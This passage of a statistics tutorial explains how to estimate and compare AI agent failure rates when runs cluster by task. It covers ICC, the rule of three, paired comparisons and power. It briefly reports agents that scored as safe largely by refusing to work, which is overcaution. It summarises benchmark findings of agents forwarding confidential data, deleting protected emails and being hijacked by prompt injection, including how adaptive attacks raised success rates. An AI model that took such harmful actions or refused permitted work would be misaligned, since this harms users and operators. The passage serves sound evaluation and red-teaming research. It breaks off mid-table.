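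An agent's rare failures could be concentrated in one task or spread across several. Suppose that in the original invented data the agent leaked passwords only on task 40, and that the eight failures on tasks 31 to 36 were all deleted messages. Leaks would have a rate of 2.5% and an ICC of 1, while deletions would have a rate of 2% and an ICC of 0.04. Neither ICC is close to the 0.48 for all failures combined.

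A borrowed ICC may also be on the wrong scale. The design effect requires the ICC for proportions, but logistic models give ICCs on the log-odds scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that, for clinical events, ICCs from logistic models were much larger than those for proportions. The log-odds model with a standard deviation of 3 between tasks, which produces data much like the invented table, has an ICC of 0.73 on the log-odds scale.

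### Showing the limit over a range

Since no single ICC is safe to assume, evaluators can show the upper limit for several values. The table does this for the clean result, using both the effective sample size and the previous section's beta-binomial model for clustered data.

| Assumed ICC | Effective sample size | Exact limit with that sample size | Beta-binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
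| 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 122 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.48 | 80 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 56 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The two methods disagree because the ICC determines the variance of the failure rate but not the chance of seeing no failures. For example, two populations can both have an ICC of 0.48. In the first, a few tasks fail about half the time and the rest never fail. A result with no failures then gives a limit of 3.6%, because extra runs on the tasks that never fail add no information. In the second, a few tasks always fail and the rest share the same small failure rate. Extra runs on any task would tend to produce failures if that rate were higher, so the limit is 0.6%. These two limits are the extremes for that ICC. The effective sample size gives a limit close to 3.6%, and the beta distribution gives one between the two extremes.

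It also helps to report how low the ICC must be for a claim to hold, so that readers who doubt it is that low can reject the claim. *Lipid Indicators and Low Bone Mass Among Taiwanese Adults*, a health study that lacked the data to adjust for clustering, reports how large the design effect would have to be to overturn each result. The claim that the repaired agent fails less than 1% of the time requires an ICC below 0.10 when calculated from the effective sample size, or below about 0.24 under the beta-binomial model.

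Someone making a safety argument could report that the agent had no failures on forty tasks with 25 runs each, and that the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks of the same kind is 7.2%, whatever the ICC. They could add the 3.7% limit as a secondary figure, along with the assumed ICC, but they shouldn't quote the 0.3% limit for new tasks.

### When there are a few failures

If the agent fails at least once, evaluators can estimate the ICC, use it to calculate the effective sample size, and use that size in an interval designed for small proportions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* also multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t distribution for the number of clusters. For the original invented data, this reduces the effective sample size from 74 to 70.

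The Wilson interval, with n as the effective sample size, r as the observed rate and z = 1.96, is:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is more complicated to calculate. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

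| Method | Two-sided 95% interval for the 8% | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all 400 runs independent | 5.5% to 11.1% | Every run is a new task |
| Exact, effective sample size | 2.9% to 17.0% | Tasks are independent, and clustered runs behave like fewer independent ones |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 3.6% to 16.8% | The same, plus a normal approximation |
| Beta-binomial with a prior | 5% to 18% | Task failure rates follow a beta distribution, and the prior is reasonable |

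In the classifier paper's simulations, 20 people each wrote about 30 texts, the classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and the ICC was about 0.1. An interval closely related to the Wilson interval covered the true accuracy 93.0% of the time when it used only the effective sample size, and 94.7% when it also corrected for the small number of clusters. The simulations used only one average accuracy and one ICC, so they are weaker evidence of how the interval performs when failures are rarer or clustering is stronger.

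For very low rates, the exact method is safer. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* notes that its coverage is at least the nominal level, while the Wilson interval's coverage can differ from that level when the true rate is very close to zero or one. For forty independent tasks with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is 6.3%. But an agent with a true failure rate of 6.5% would have a 6.8% chance of completing all forty without a failure, so the limit would fall below its true rate more often than the nominal 5%.

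### Three failure rates that reports confuse

A report that an agent "fails 8% of the time" could mean any of three things. For the original invented data, they are:

- **The chance that a random run fails.** This is 32/400, or 8%, with a standard error of 3.1 points for new tasks.
- **The share of tasks on which the agent ever fails.** This is 10/40, or 25%, with a standard error of 6.9 points. It is meaningless without the number of runs, because it can only rise as runs are added.
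- **The chance of at least one failure in k attempts at one task.** For a given task with failure probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 10% failure rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance.

To estimate the chance of at least one failure in k runs of a randomly chosen task, we take every possible set of k runs from each task's ten, find the share of sets that contain a failure, and average that share over the forty tasks.

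| Attempts at one task | Chance of at least one failure | Same chance if all runs were independent at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 25% | 57% |

The estimated chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, averaged over tasks, equals the observed share of tasks with any failure. Beyond ten attempts, the estimate depends on the thirty tasks with no failures, some of which might fail once in a hundred runs. The beta-binomial model gives a 36% chance of at least one failure in a hundred attempts, but this is an extrapolation because no task had more than ten runs.

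The first quantity is relevant to a company whose users each give the agent a different job once. The third is relevant when an attacker can keep trying or a scheduled job repeats every morning. For the repaired agent, 7.2% is an upper limit on the share of new tasks with any failure in 25 runs. It is also an upper limit on the first quantity, which can't be larger than that share.

### ClawsBench

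*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Twenty-four of its 44 tasks are safety tasks. A program compares the databases before and after each run and gives a negative score for harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs with a negative score.

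Each agent attempted each task five times. An earlier pilot, in which one agent attempted 40 tasks 30 times each, had an ICC of 0.48, so Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks to calculate their intervals. That ICC is the same as in the invented data, but they don't say which score it describes. When the agents had guides to the services and a list of safety and working rules, unsafe action rates ranged from 7% to 33%.

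| Model and agent software | Unsafe action rate | 95% interval | ICC implied by the interval's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 7% | 0% to 15% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 10% | 3% to 19% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 23% | 11% to 35% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 23% | 8% to 40% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 33% | 21% to 47% | 0.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published intervals, which are rounded to whole percentages. Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite both reached 23%, but the calculation suggests that Opus 4.6 failed consistently on a few tasks, while Flash-Lite's failures were more scattered. Using the pilot's 0.48 for Opus 4.6 would have made its interval too narrow.

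Several agents without the guides and rules had no unsafe runs, and the paper reports their rate as 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%. Counting each of the 24 tasks once gives an upper limit of 11.7%. Even that is only weak evidence of safety, because these agents did very little. On OpenClaw, between 39% and 65% of such runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent completes a safety task without harm, which was 0% or 1% for most of the agents with no unsafe runs.

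The intervals support claims about new safety tasks written in the same way. They don't give the rate of unsafe actions in ordinary office work, because Li and colleagues designed the 24 tasks to provoke violations and caution that rates on naturalistic tasks could differ. The researchers also wrote the rules after studying failures on 40 of the same 44 tasks, so agents with those rules may do worse on new tasks. Someone making a safety argument could quote the 7% for GPT-5.4 along with the interval's upper end of 15% and the purpose of the tasks. They should also mention that, according to the paper, the rate was low partly because the agent refused to work.

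### Many attacks on few scenarios

Tests of prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, repeat attempts far more often. In these tests, each scenario is a task and each successful attack is a failure. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise quickly with the number of attempts. In published results it rises more slowly, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

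| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if all attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 with thinking, 40 coding scenarios | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67% |

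The first row comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, and attack success rates differed widely between them. The results show that hijacking was possible, but five tasks are far too few to estimate the success rate on new ones. Even if all five attacks had failed every time, the upper limit would have been 45%. A safety argument should report the five results separately, as CAISI recommends, because the 57% average does not show which harms are likely.

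The second row is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). In the coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 scenarios were breached at least once. If the 8,000 attempts are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.08 percentage points. The card doesn't list successes by scenario, but with about 45 successes across 13 scenarios, the clustered standard error would be between 0.13 points, if the successes were spread evenly, and 0.41 points, if one scenario had most of them.

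The count of breached scenarios is the better figure to quote for a persistent attacker. The Wilson interval for the share of scenarios breached is 20% to 48%, if new scenarios resemble these forty. But the attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive. An attacker who had never seen the scenario might do worse. The attacker breached only four scenarios with additional filters on, so anyone quoting the result also has to state which safeguards were active.

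*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports the same system card's finding of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result gives an upper limit of 2.3% of scenarios for this attacker and this number of attempts. Ten attempts at each scenario would reduce the pooled limit to 0.23% without adding any new scenarios.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With about 21,000 attempts per model on average, the pooled standard error for the 0.5% rate, which treats attempts as independent, would be only 0.05 percentage points. But the attempts are clustered both by scenario and by participant. There were just 41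 scenarios, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

The competition's success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt, because participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Someone making a safety argument can cite the finding that participants found at least one successful attack on every model, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises. They can't use the 0.5% as the chance that a real-world attack will succeed, because nobody sampled real attacks.

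Zero failures against one set of attacks is even weaker evidence, because attackers adapt. When CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on held-out user tasks rose from 11% to 81%. An interval calculated from the old attacks would not have covered that increase. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attacks on one AI assistant provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for further attacks of the same kind on the same assistant.

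### Reliability of 99% and above

A researcher at METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 times out of 100, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3/0.01 = 300. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the type of task that the agent fails in use. Repeating 30 tasks ten times each would not be a substitute, because 30 tasks with no failures still leave an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate.

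Three hundred tasks is also close to the minimum, because that many are enough only if the agent never fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what a 99% standard allows, would complete 300 independent tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. With one failure, the evaluators would need about 475 tasks to keep the upper limit at 1%.

METR's researcher adds that measuring a 99% time horizon requires far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be broken, unfair or wrongly graded. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

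Safety engineering often requires a much lower limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent tasks without a dangerous failure. The paper leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. Forty tasks without a failure can't distinguish such an agent from a safe one. If that 1% consists of particular tasks, a random sample of forty would miss all of them about two times out of three, however often the evaluators ran each task.

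## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Evaluators often want to know which of two agents is better. If a second agent attempts the same forty tasks as the invented agent, an unlucky draw of hard tasks raises both failure rates, and most of that error cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. We may therefore be able to detect a difference of two or three points, even though the invented agent's 8% failure rate has a standard error of 3.1 points for new tasks.

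### What pairing removes

Suppose two agents attempt the same n tasks, T times each. The paired difference for a task is the first agent's failure rate on it minus the second agent's. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two overall failure rates, so pairing changes only the error bar.

1. Each observed task failure rate is the agent's true rate on that task plus the luck of its T runs.
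2. The true rates vary between tasks with variances B₁ and B₂. The variance of their difference, D, is B₁ + B₂ minus twice their covariance.
3. The two agents' luck is independent, so it adds (W₁ + W₂)/T, where W₁ and W₂ are their within-task variances.
4. Averaging over n tasks divides everything by n:

variance of the difference = D/n + (W₁ + W₂)/(nT)

An unpaired calculation adds the squares of the two agents' standard errors, which replaces D with B₁ + B₂. Pairing therefore removes only the covariance, which is large when the same tasks are hard for both agents and zero when a task's difficulty for one agent is unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

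Miller derives this for language models and calls the gain "free", since it takes no extra runs. One worked example in the paper needs correcting. For two models with equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 and no run noise, Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half. Miller also recommends publishing the correlation between two models' task scores, because readers can then work out the paired standard error from the separate ones:

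paired SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation

### The invented comparison

Suppose the second agent runs each of the forty invented tasks ten times, with its own environment seeds, and fails 24 times in 400, or 6%. Of the thirty tasks that the first agent always passed, the second agent always passes 28 and fails two once each. These are the failures on the other ten:

| Task | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
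|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

1. Over all forty tasks, the differences add up to 8 failures, or 2.0 percentage points.
2. As rates, the squared differences add up to 0.300. Subtracting 40 × 0.02² leaves 0.284.
3. Dividing by 39 gives 0.00728, the variance of the task differences.
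4. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0135, or 1.35 points.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, clustered by task | 4.05 points | −5.9 to 9.9 |
| All runs treated as independent | 1.80 points | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| Paired by task | 1.35 points | −0.6 to 4.6 |

The correlation between the two agents' task failure rates is 0.91, so pairing shrinks the standard error to a third of the unpaired one. The confidence interval for the difference still includes zero, so the evaluators can't conclude that the second agent is better.

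Pooling all runs made the error bar far too narrow for one agent's failure rate on new tasks, but it makes the error bar too wide for this comparison. The pooled formula divides the between-task variance by 400 runs instead of 40 tasks, so it includes only a tenth of the contribution that variance should make to a single agent's error bar. Nearly all of that variance cancels in this comparison, so even a tenth is too much. With ten runs per task and similar between-task variances, the pooled error bar is too wide only if the agents' true failure rates have a correlation above about 0.9. If the correlation here were 0.5, the correct standard error would be 3.1 points and the pooled 1.80 would be much too small.

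Almost all the remaining error is run-to-run noise. The within-task variances are 0.0389 and 0.0344. With ten runs per task, a tenth of their sum, 0.00733, is the noise expected in the variance of the task differences. That is slightly more than the total variance of those differences, so the estimate of D is just below zero. More runs would therefore help much more here than for a single agent's failure rate. Doubling them to twenty per task would cut the standard error to about 0.96 points, enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero if the difference stayed at 2.0.

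Forty tasks are too few to show that D is zero, though. If it were really 0.003, the standard error would still be 0.9 points even with unlimited runs. Some evaluators deliberately leave D out. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of machine-learning agents, calculates paired intervals by keeping its tasks fixed and resampling only the runs. It notes that differences in task difficulty then cancel. This method also leaves out any tendency for one agent to be relatively better on some tasks than on others, which would matter for new tasks.

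### When tasks come in families

To allow for families, we apply the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores. Suppose the failures fall into the ten invented families like this:

| Family | First agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D and E, each | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| F to J, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.8 failures per family. The squared deviations from that average sum to 53.6. Multiplying this sum by 10/9, dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 6.2 points for an unpaired calculation. With the multiplier of 2.26 for ten families, the paired interval for new templates runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points.

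Clustering doesn't always matter this much. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tests programming agents on 84 game-engine tasks that share 11 game worlds. Clustering by world raised the standard errors of the agents' scores by only 6% on average, because results within a world were no more alike than results from different worlds.

Repeatedly splitting the same tasks is no substitute for clustering. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares methods on many random splits of one pool of task families. It warns that the standard error across splits shows only how sensitive the result is to the split, and it resamples whole families to get an interval for new families.

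### Pairing runs and pairing seeds

Run 3 of the first agent and run 3 of the second share only the task. As Wang points out, an agent's runs on one task are interchangeable, so evaluators could match them in any order. Subtracting scores run by run therefore removes no noise, and a variance estimate based on one arbitrary matching is less accurate than one that uses every possible pair of runs.

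Environment seeds are different, because a seed can give both agents the same mailbox with the hostile message in the same place. If a layout is hard for both, its effect cancels too. With s seeds per task and k runs per seed, the run-noise term splits in two:

(E₁ + E₂ − 2 × covariance of the seed effects)/(ns) + (R₁ + R₂)/(nsk)

As before, E is the environment variance and R is the run variance. Evaluators who calculate the standard error from the task differences don't have to change anything, because the seed effects cancel within each difference.

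Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy whose government learns a tax policy. Over 22 shared seeds, outcomes with and without a universal basic income had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval that included zero. Each seed in that study governs a whole training run, so it probably affects the outcome much more than the layout of a mailbox would. Sharma also notes that pairing increases variance if the correlation is negative.

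Two runs with the same seed can still face different conditions. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why, using simulated epidemics. The program draws random numbers from a fixed sequence. Adding a placebo vaccine uses one extra draw per person, which changes the numbers that all later events receive. The same would happen in an agent test that draws a simulated user's replies during the run, once the two agents take different actions. The paper's remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the event's identity. Conditions fully set before the run, such as the contents of a mailbox, don't have this problem.

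The protocol in *Belief-State Engine* tests every method on the same 300 environment seeds, although the reported main comparison uses 40. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* shows why matching test conditions matters. Attack success rates differed by up to 5 points between two runs of the same undefended agent that were identical except for a setting that changed the order of its tools. The apparent benefit of one defence was 4.5 points under one setting and 1.8 under another. The paper recommends testing the defended and undefended agents under the same set of randomly drawn tool orders. This cancels the effect of tool order that the two agents share, but not any differences in how well the defence works under different orders.

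### Wang's comparison of all pairs

Wang's study, posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured paired noise across many benchmarks. In its terminology, "data noise" comes from the choice of questions (D in the notation above), "prediction noise" comes from different answers to the same question (W₁ + W₂), and "total noise" includes both.

Wang calculated all three for every pair of models on each benchmark, using millions of graded answers, and plotted the pairs whose scores were within five standard errors of each other. Each model had about 1,000 answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The SWE-bench Verified data came from the public leaderboard and had only one answer per model for each task, so they can't be used to separate the two kinds of noise.

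Total noise turned out to be predictable. When two models of similar ability answer each question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly the same as the standard error of either score. An unpaired calculation would give a figure 1.4 times as large. We would expect the paired result if the same questions are hard for both models and about half of each model's variance lies between questions, much as in the invented data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the difference between two models that each solve about 80% would have a standard error of 4.4 points unpaired and 3.1 paired. Even with pairing, a gap of less than about 6 points could be noise.

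Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, at least at ordinary temperature settings. Models with similar overall scores tend to do well on the same questions, so most of the data noise cancels in a comparison, but the prediction noise does not. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more precise. In Wang's example of a coding model in training, scored on SWE-bench, averaging raises the z-score (the difference in scores divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5. By convention, a result is significant above 1.96. Getting the same increase by adding tasks would take about four times as many tasks, assuming the difference in scores stayed the same.

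Wang acknowledges that all the data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern might not hold for other measures, and that the study does not correct for clustering. Both limits affect safety evaluations, where failures can be rare and concentrated in a few templates, and two agents with similar overall rates might fail on different templates.

Repeated runs also stop helping at some point. *OpenGameEval* ran 13 models 16 times on each task, but the smallest difference it could reliably detect between the median pair of models was still 9.2 points. That implies a paired standard error of about 3.3 points. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome can't exceed 0.25, so run noise can explain at most about a third of the squared standard error, and the rest must come from the tasks.

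### Significance tests

With one run per task, evaluators usually use McNemar's test. It compares b, the number of tasks only the first agent failed, with c, the number only the second failed, and ignores tasks on which both had the same result. If the agents are equally good, the b + c tasks should split between the two groups like tosses of a fair coin. The z-score is about (b − c)/√(b + c), and the binomial distribution gives an exact p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the agents are equally good. Wang shows that a bootstrap over questions gives nearly the same answer.

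*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect permissions, applies McNemar's test to 45 pairs of scenarios under two conditions. It states its assumption that the pairs are independent. It also warns against pooling results from several models, which would count each scenario once per model and make the p-value too small.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) cautions that the test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much another run would differ. That is true, but the p-value still allows for luck in the runs, because a lucky run is as likely to favour one agent as the other. A single run can't, however, show how much of the disagreement between two agents is luck.

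When agents run each task several times, evaluators should average each task's runs before testing for a difference between agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs per task, subtracts one condition's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences over 93 or 100 tasks. It also uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences so that a few extreme tasks can't dominate the result. The test suits measures like cost. For a safety failure rate, the extreme tasks may matter most, so the average difference should stay the main result.

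Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, describes an exact test for repeated runs:

1. For each task, subtract one agent's number of failures from the other's.
2. Add up the differences.
3. Flip the sign of each task's whole difference in every possible combination.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the invented comparison, eleven tasks have a nonzero difference, which gives 2,048 combinations. The total is at least 8 in either direction in 436 of them, so the p-value is 0.21.

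A common mistake is to apply McNemar's test to all the runs as if each were a separate task. Singh gives an example from an early version of a benchmark that tests the memory of coding agents, in which two memory systems attempted 22 tasks three times each. Of the 65 usable pairs of runs, only the first system succeeded in 24 and only the second in 3. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.00005, while a test that flipped each task's runs together gave 0.007. The difference stayed significant after a correction for five comparisons (p = 0.037), but not when Singh reduced each task to the majority result of its three runs.

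For the invented agents, the mistake instead makes the p-value depend on how the runs happen to be numbered. The total difference is always 8, but the number of disagreements depends on which runs we match, so McNemar's test on the 400 pairs could give any p-value from about 0.08 to 0.26. *AgentRewind* (2026) averages the runs of each of its 82 tasks before pairing and uses the run-by-run version only as a sensitivity check.

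### Overlapping error bars

Readers often compare two agents by checking whether their error bars overlap, which can miss a difference that a paired interval detects. The invented agents' 95% intervals run from 1.8% to 14.2% and from 1.0% to 11.0%, and they would still overlap however many times the tasks were rerun. With forty runs per task and the same failure rates, these intervals would barely change, but the paired interval for the difference would be about 0.7 to 3.3 points, which excludes zero.

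Wang also explains that one error bar per agent can't solve this, because the error in a difference depends on how similar the two agents are. Each agent would need a different error bar for every agent it is compared with. Evaluators can instead pick one agent as the baseline and plot every other agent's paired difference from it.

### Missing runs

Pairing works only if both agents are scored on the same tasks. Suppose all ten of the second agent's runs on task 40 crash and the evaluators drop them. The second agent's failure rate falls to 15/390, or 3.8%. The first agent's rate is 8%, so the apparent difference more than doubles, to 4.2 points. On the 39 tasks that both agents completed, the difference is 1.8 points.

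Singh counts a run only if the corresponding run of the other agent is also valid. That rule makes sense when the two runs share an environment seed. When they don't, evaluators can keep all the valid runs and compare the task averages, as long as each agent has at least one valid run on every task compared.

Scoring crashes as ordinary outcomes can be worse than dropping them. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* describes runs in which the model's server rejected every request and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. A defence that caused such rejections would look perfect. The paper gives failed runs a separate verdict, "inconclusive", and reports how many there were. An agent that runs normally but takes no action is still scored, because doing nothing is the agent's own behaviour.

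### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% level, twenty independent comparisons between equally good agents have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or less. With m comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

*SudoBench* makes no such correction and bases its conclusions on patterns that appear across many models. This is reasonable up to a point, but the models all face the same scenarios, so a few unusual scenarios could produce the same pattern in all of them. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* corrects its ten comparisons and also addresses this problem by adding up all the agents' results on each task and testing the totals, with the task as the unit.

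*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. Four gaps were too small to detect reliably even with pairing, and clustering by subject raised that number to six. The general pattern remained after a correction for multiple comparisons.

A large number of pairs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each agent appears in many of them. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) examines 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which form 8,911 pairs. About 16% of the pairs were within five points of each other. If the entries are meant to represent future agents, the interval for that share should be more than twice as wide as one calculated as if the pairs were independent. In a simple model with 160 entries,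 intervals that ignored the overlap contained the true value only 16% of the time. Huang notes that Wang's study addresses a different question, since it measures the noise within each pair. But its general patterns also come from models that recur in many pairs, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to how well those patterns would hold for new models.

### When the interval includes zero

A difference that isn't significant may still be real. *Terminal Agents* (2026) made six paired comparisons between two variants of a model, with one run per task. It found no significant differences after Holm's correction and concluded that the variants showed no consistent difference in success rate. The intervals included zero, but that alone doesn't show that the variants are equally good. Singh more carefully describes a similar result, 95 successes against 89 in 180 runs each, as "not evidence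 of equivalence".

A small test can miss a real improvement, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. Their system automatically revises an agent's memory and accepts a revision only if it does well on a separate set of tasks. One revision raised the success rate by 6.2 points on 12 tasks with four attempts each, but the interval ran from −8.3 to 22.9, so the system rejected it. On 86 other tasks, the same revision later did 11.9 points better than the starting version, with an interval that excluded zero.

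Conversely, a significant difference may be too small to matter. Wang imagines one model that has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another that has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, that one-point difference becomes significant, but evaluators still have to judge whether it matters. For the invented agents, the interval from −0.6 to 4.6 points means that switching to the second agent could prevent up to 460 failures in 10,000 jobs or cause about 60 more, if the company's jobs resemble the tested tasks.

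## Choosing how many tasks and runs to use, and reporting the result

If the two invented agents really differ by 2 points, a paired comparison with forty tasks and ten runs each has only about a 32% chance of giving a significant result. Evaluators with rough values for the variance components can calculate this chance before the first run, then decide whether to spend their budget on more tasks or more runs.

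### More tasks or more runs

For a single agent, the variance of the mean is B/n + W/(nT). With the invented components (B = 0.0357 and W = 0.0389), other designs would give these standard errors for new tasks:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.0 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 2.1 points |
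| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.4 points |

If the total number of runs is fixed, W/(nT) is fixed too, and only B/n depends on how evaluators divide the runs. The variance is therefore lowest when they use as many tasks as possible and run each one once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reaches the same conclusion and adds that repeating tasks is worthwhile only when there are no more tasks to add.

This ignores the cost of a new task, which someone has to write, test and equip with a grader. Suppose a task costs c1 and a run costs c2:

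1. A budget C pays for n tasks with T runs each, so C = n(c1 + c2T).
2. The variance of the mean is (B + W/T)/n. Substituting for n gives (B + W/T)(c1 + c2T)/C.
3. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on T. One, Bc2T, grows with T, and the other, Wc1/T, shrinks.
4. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best T = √(c1W/(c2B))

If a task costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per task for the invented agent is √(20 × 0.0389/0.0357), or about 5. Ten runs would be best if a task cost as much as 92 runs.

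A rough estimate of the costs is enough, because the standard error changes slowly near the best number of runs per task. If writing a task costs as much as 20 runs, the original design costs as much as 1,200 runs. The same money would buy 48 tasks with five runs each, which would lower the standard error from 3.1 points to 3.0. It would also buy 52 tasks with three runs each (3.1 points) or 57 tasks with one run each (3.6 points).

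To compare two agents, we replace B with D, W with W₁ + W₂, and c2 with the cost of one run of each agent. If D were 0.003 for the invented agents, the best number of runs would be about 16 per agent.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to weigh power against budget when choosing how many test items and trials to use. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

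Miller gives a formula for the number of independent tasks needed to detect a difference δ. In the notation used here, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + (W₁ + W₂)/T)/δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose question scores are evenly spread, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run noise. Miller uses a D of 1/9, which gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions. That value comes from the pairing slip described in the previous section. The correct D under these assumptions is 1/12, which gives 727 questions.

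The assumption that runs add no noise matters more. It suits multiple-choice tests, where evaluators can read the model's probability for each answer, but agent evaluations have no equivalent. If a model's pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and each run either passes or fails, its average within-task variance is 1/6.

| Assumptions, for a 3-point difference | Questions needed |
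|---|---|
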